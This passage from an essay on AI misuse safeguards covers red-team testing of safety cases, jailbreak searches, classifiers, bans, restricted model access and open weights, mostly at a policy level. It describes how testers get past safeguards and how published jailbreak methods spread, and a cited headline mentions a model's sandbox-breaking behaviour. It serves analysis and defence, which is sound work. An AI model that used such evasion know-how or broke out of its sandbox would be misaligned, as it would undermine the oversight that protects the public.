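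Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to test anything else. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts but have extra hours added to their totals. A second team tests the identity checks to measure how many hours to add.

Here is an invented example in which safeguards make all the work take four times as long.

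| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 9 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 years | 1 | 2% | 50% | 15% |
| **Expected successes** | | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

Safeguards cut the expected number of successes by 86%. Most of the benefit comes from people who give up early. The single two-year attempt accounts for 22% of expected successes with the unprotected model and 45% with the protected one, so the safeguards make the remaining risk more concentrated.

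The formula also uses one average for damage. If the two-year attacker would do ten times as much damage as any other successful attacker, that attacker accounts for 89% of the remaining harm, and the total is about five times the table's figure. A developer could fix this by letting D depend on t, but would then need to know how much more damage persistent attackers do.

### The attackers outside the safety case

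The safety case covers only individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. That includes a very persistent novice, provided that the experts' estimate of willingness allows for one, but not a skilled attacker. It would also exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money. The safety case assumes that the assistant can't add much risk by helping the people it excludes, and supports this with experts' judgement of the results of capability tests.

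The assumption looks weaker for the models of 2026. In its June announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking far more biology requests than before. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it had "reason for concern about well-resourced malicious actors" seeking help with very risky research.

How much it matters that a safety case leaves out a skilled team depends on how much AI helps experts, which uplift trials have hardly measured. Suppose that, alongside the 100 attempts in the table, such a team makes one attempt with a 50% chance of success despite the safeguards. Expected successes rise from 0.33 to 0.83, while the estimate in the safety case stays at 0.33. But if the team would have had a 40% chance without AI, the model has added only 0.1 expected successes.

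The safety case also assumes that individual testers are "more competent on average" than individual novices. This could be true even if many novices are better than the average tester. If skill follows a bell curve and the average tester is two standard deviations above the average novice, about 2.3% of novices, or 114 out of 5,000, would still be better than that tester. Using every tester's curve instead of the average preserves some of this variation, but a small red team may not include anyone as skilled as the best attacker.

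A real attacker may put in far more effort than a tester, so it is sensible for developers to give testers advantages that attackers lack. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind might tell testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen them during the test. It is unclear how large the advantage should be, and Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate the difficulty of defeating safeguards to overall risk.

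One skilled person can also help every novice by publishing a method that defeats the safeguards. In the invented example, expected successes would then rise from 0.33 back to 2.3. Clymer and colleagues plan for this by keeping the red team working after release, paying people who report weaknesses, and requiring the developer to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation of a complete failure, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still need time to carry out an attack.

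Those three months come from example settings rather than measurements. The simulation also assumes that the published method attracts no new attackers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, and that the results will be very uncertain in practice. The approach is most useful for showing which estimate matters. If the result depends mainly on the few people who would persist for two years, the developer should study them instead of testing more safeguards against people who give up in a week.

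### Classifiers and bans in 2026

By late 2026, the largest developers were combining several kinds of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists training, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring. These safeguards affect ordinary offenders and rare attackers differently.

| Safeguard | Effect on many ordinary offenders | Effect on a rare, skilled attacker | Main cost |
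|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Stop most of them | Mainly cause delay | Blocked harmless requests |
| Account bans | Cut short a series of offences | Help only if the preparation is visible | Wrongly banned users |
| Restricted access | Keeps nearly all of them out | Keeps out outsiders, but perhaps not insiders | Lost legitimate work |
| Withholding model weights | Keeps the other safeguards in force | Prevents unmonitored use | Less open research |
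| Defences outside the model | Reduce success or damage | Reduce success or damage | Money and time |

Anthropic's classifiers illustrate the trade-off. When they detect a risky request to Fable, the public version of the company's strongest model, a weaker model answers instead. In June this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected most questions about biology and chemistry. By August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

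Anthropic says that protection is as strong as before. This is plausible. When dangerous users are so rare, nearly all blocks affect harmless people, and a company could remove most of those blocks without helping any attacker. For the same reason, the number of blocks is not evidence that the protection still works.

Tests provide better evidence. Before the June release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It aims to make exploiting any remaining weakness take so much time and so many resources that the company can step in before anyone does it at scale. This approach suits cybercrime, where most of the harm comes from repetition, better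 than it suits a single catastrophe, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Monitoring and bans work less well against a single attack than against repeated offences. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), relies on monitors to catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". A fraudster reaches that scale gradually, so a ban after the tenth victim still protects the fraudster's next targets. Like the longer prison sentences that the RAND researchers proposed, a ban prevents only later offences, so it can stop a single planned attack only if the company recognises the preparation.

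Companies also have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The last two mostly indicate how many people could use it. If developers added up the scores, a jailbreak that only one expert could find and use would rank low, even though that expert might be the person to worry about most. A company concerned about rare attackers should therefore treat a jailbreak that adds a lot of capability as urgent, whatever its other scores.

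### Restricted access to the strongest models

Anthropic offers the same underlying model at two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in their field. Customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. The product limits what people can do with the model instead of who can use it, so Anthropic needs less information about each customer.

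Other companies have also restricted access to their models. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Fried reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

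Restricted access suits a concentrated risk because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous request. But it can also keep out defenders. OpenAI admitted that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the price of Mythos and the need for approval widened the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity. A small hospital may be less able than a bank both to obtain access and to survive an attack.

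Governments may want to choose for themselves who can use a model. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

Restrictions also achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The government blocked Anthropic's models after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already pose, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic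 has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the models can repeat the comparison. The comparison applies only to those flaws, since the researchers' method didn't unlock Fable's strongest abilities.

### Open weights and defences outside the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or ban people who run the model privately, and it can't withdraw the model. This loss of control matters for ordinary crime, but it matters most for a rare attacker, who needs only one copy. Open-weight models also limit how much safeguards on closed models can reduce risk. If an attacker would have a 50% chance of success with an unprotected closed model and a 10% chance with the best open one, perfect safeguards on the closed model would still leave a 10% chance.

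Clymer and colleagues describe two ways a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. One is to remove harmful material from the training data, though that material is often useful for harmless work. The other is to erase specific knowledge after training, which hasn't worked reliably so far. If they worked, both methods would suit a concentrated risk well, because neither requires the developer to identify the attacker.

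Defences outside the AI model apply whichever model an attacker uses. In the safety-case formula, they lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does. If faster vaccines halved the deaths from a pandemic, they would halve the expected harm from both novices and experts, whereas a classifier mainly reduces the harm from novices.

AI can strengthen these defences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and recommends that they fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in the Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Pogorelec that the flaws left after each round have been fewer and subtler. For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*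 announces access to a specialised model for vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness. The benefits will probably take longer to arrive in biology, because people still have to test and manufacture a vaccine, while a browser can update itself overnight.

### What each view would choose

People who think rare, capable attackers account for most of the risk tend to favour restricted access, wide safety margins and unusually skilled testers, all focused on a few very dangerous capabilities. They can accept many false alarms to prevent one disaster. They should also be the most reluctant to publish the weights of a model that could help with a biological weapon, since nobody can undo the release.

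Anthropic's choice of classifiers for Fable 5 partly reflects this view. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, while the company's general usage rules covered ordinary fraud and intimate images made without consent. Cybersecurity fits the view only in part, because Anthropic was also worried about criminals who want money.

Someone who thinks ordinary offenders cause most of the harm would spend more on inexpensive measures that work against large numbers of people, such as fraud detection, account bans and limits on opening accounts in bulk. If these offenders all do similar amounts of harm, a safeguard that stops 95% of them prevents about 95% of the harm they would do. Someone with this view would also give more weight to the harm of blocking harmless users, and consider how much a restriction adds when other models offer the same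 help. They would support action against shared suppliers too, such as the phone-number network that Europol described.

Those who distrust the estimates prefer measures that are useful whichever of the other two views is right, such as backups, faster software repairs and better hospitals. Since nobody has measured α for AI misuse, they don't want to rely on a safeguard that removes 86% of the harm at one value and 24% at another.

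All three groups have reason to pay for faster software repairs, which protect against both amateurs and state hackers. They disagree most about restricting biological capabilities, where defences outside the model take longest to build and a single successful attack could do the most damage.
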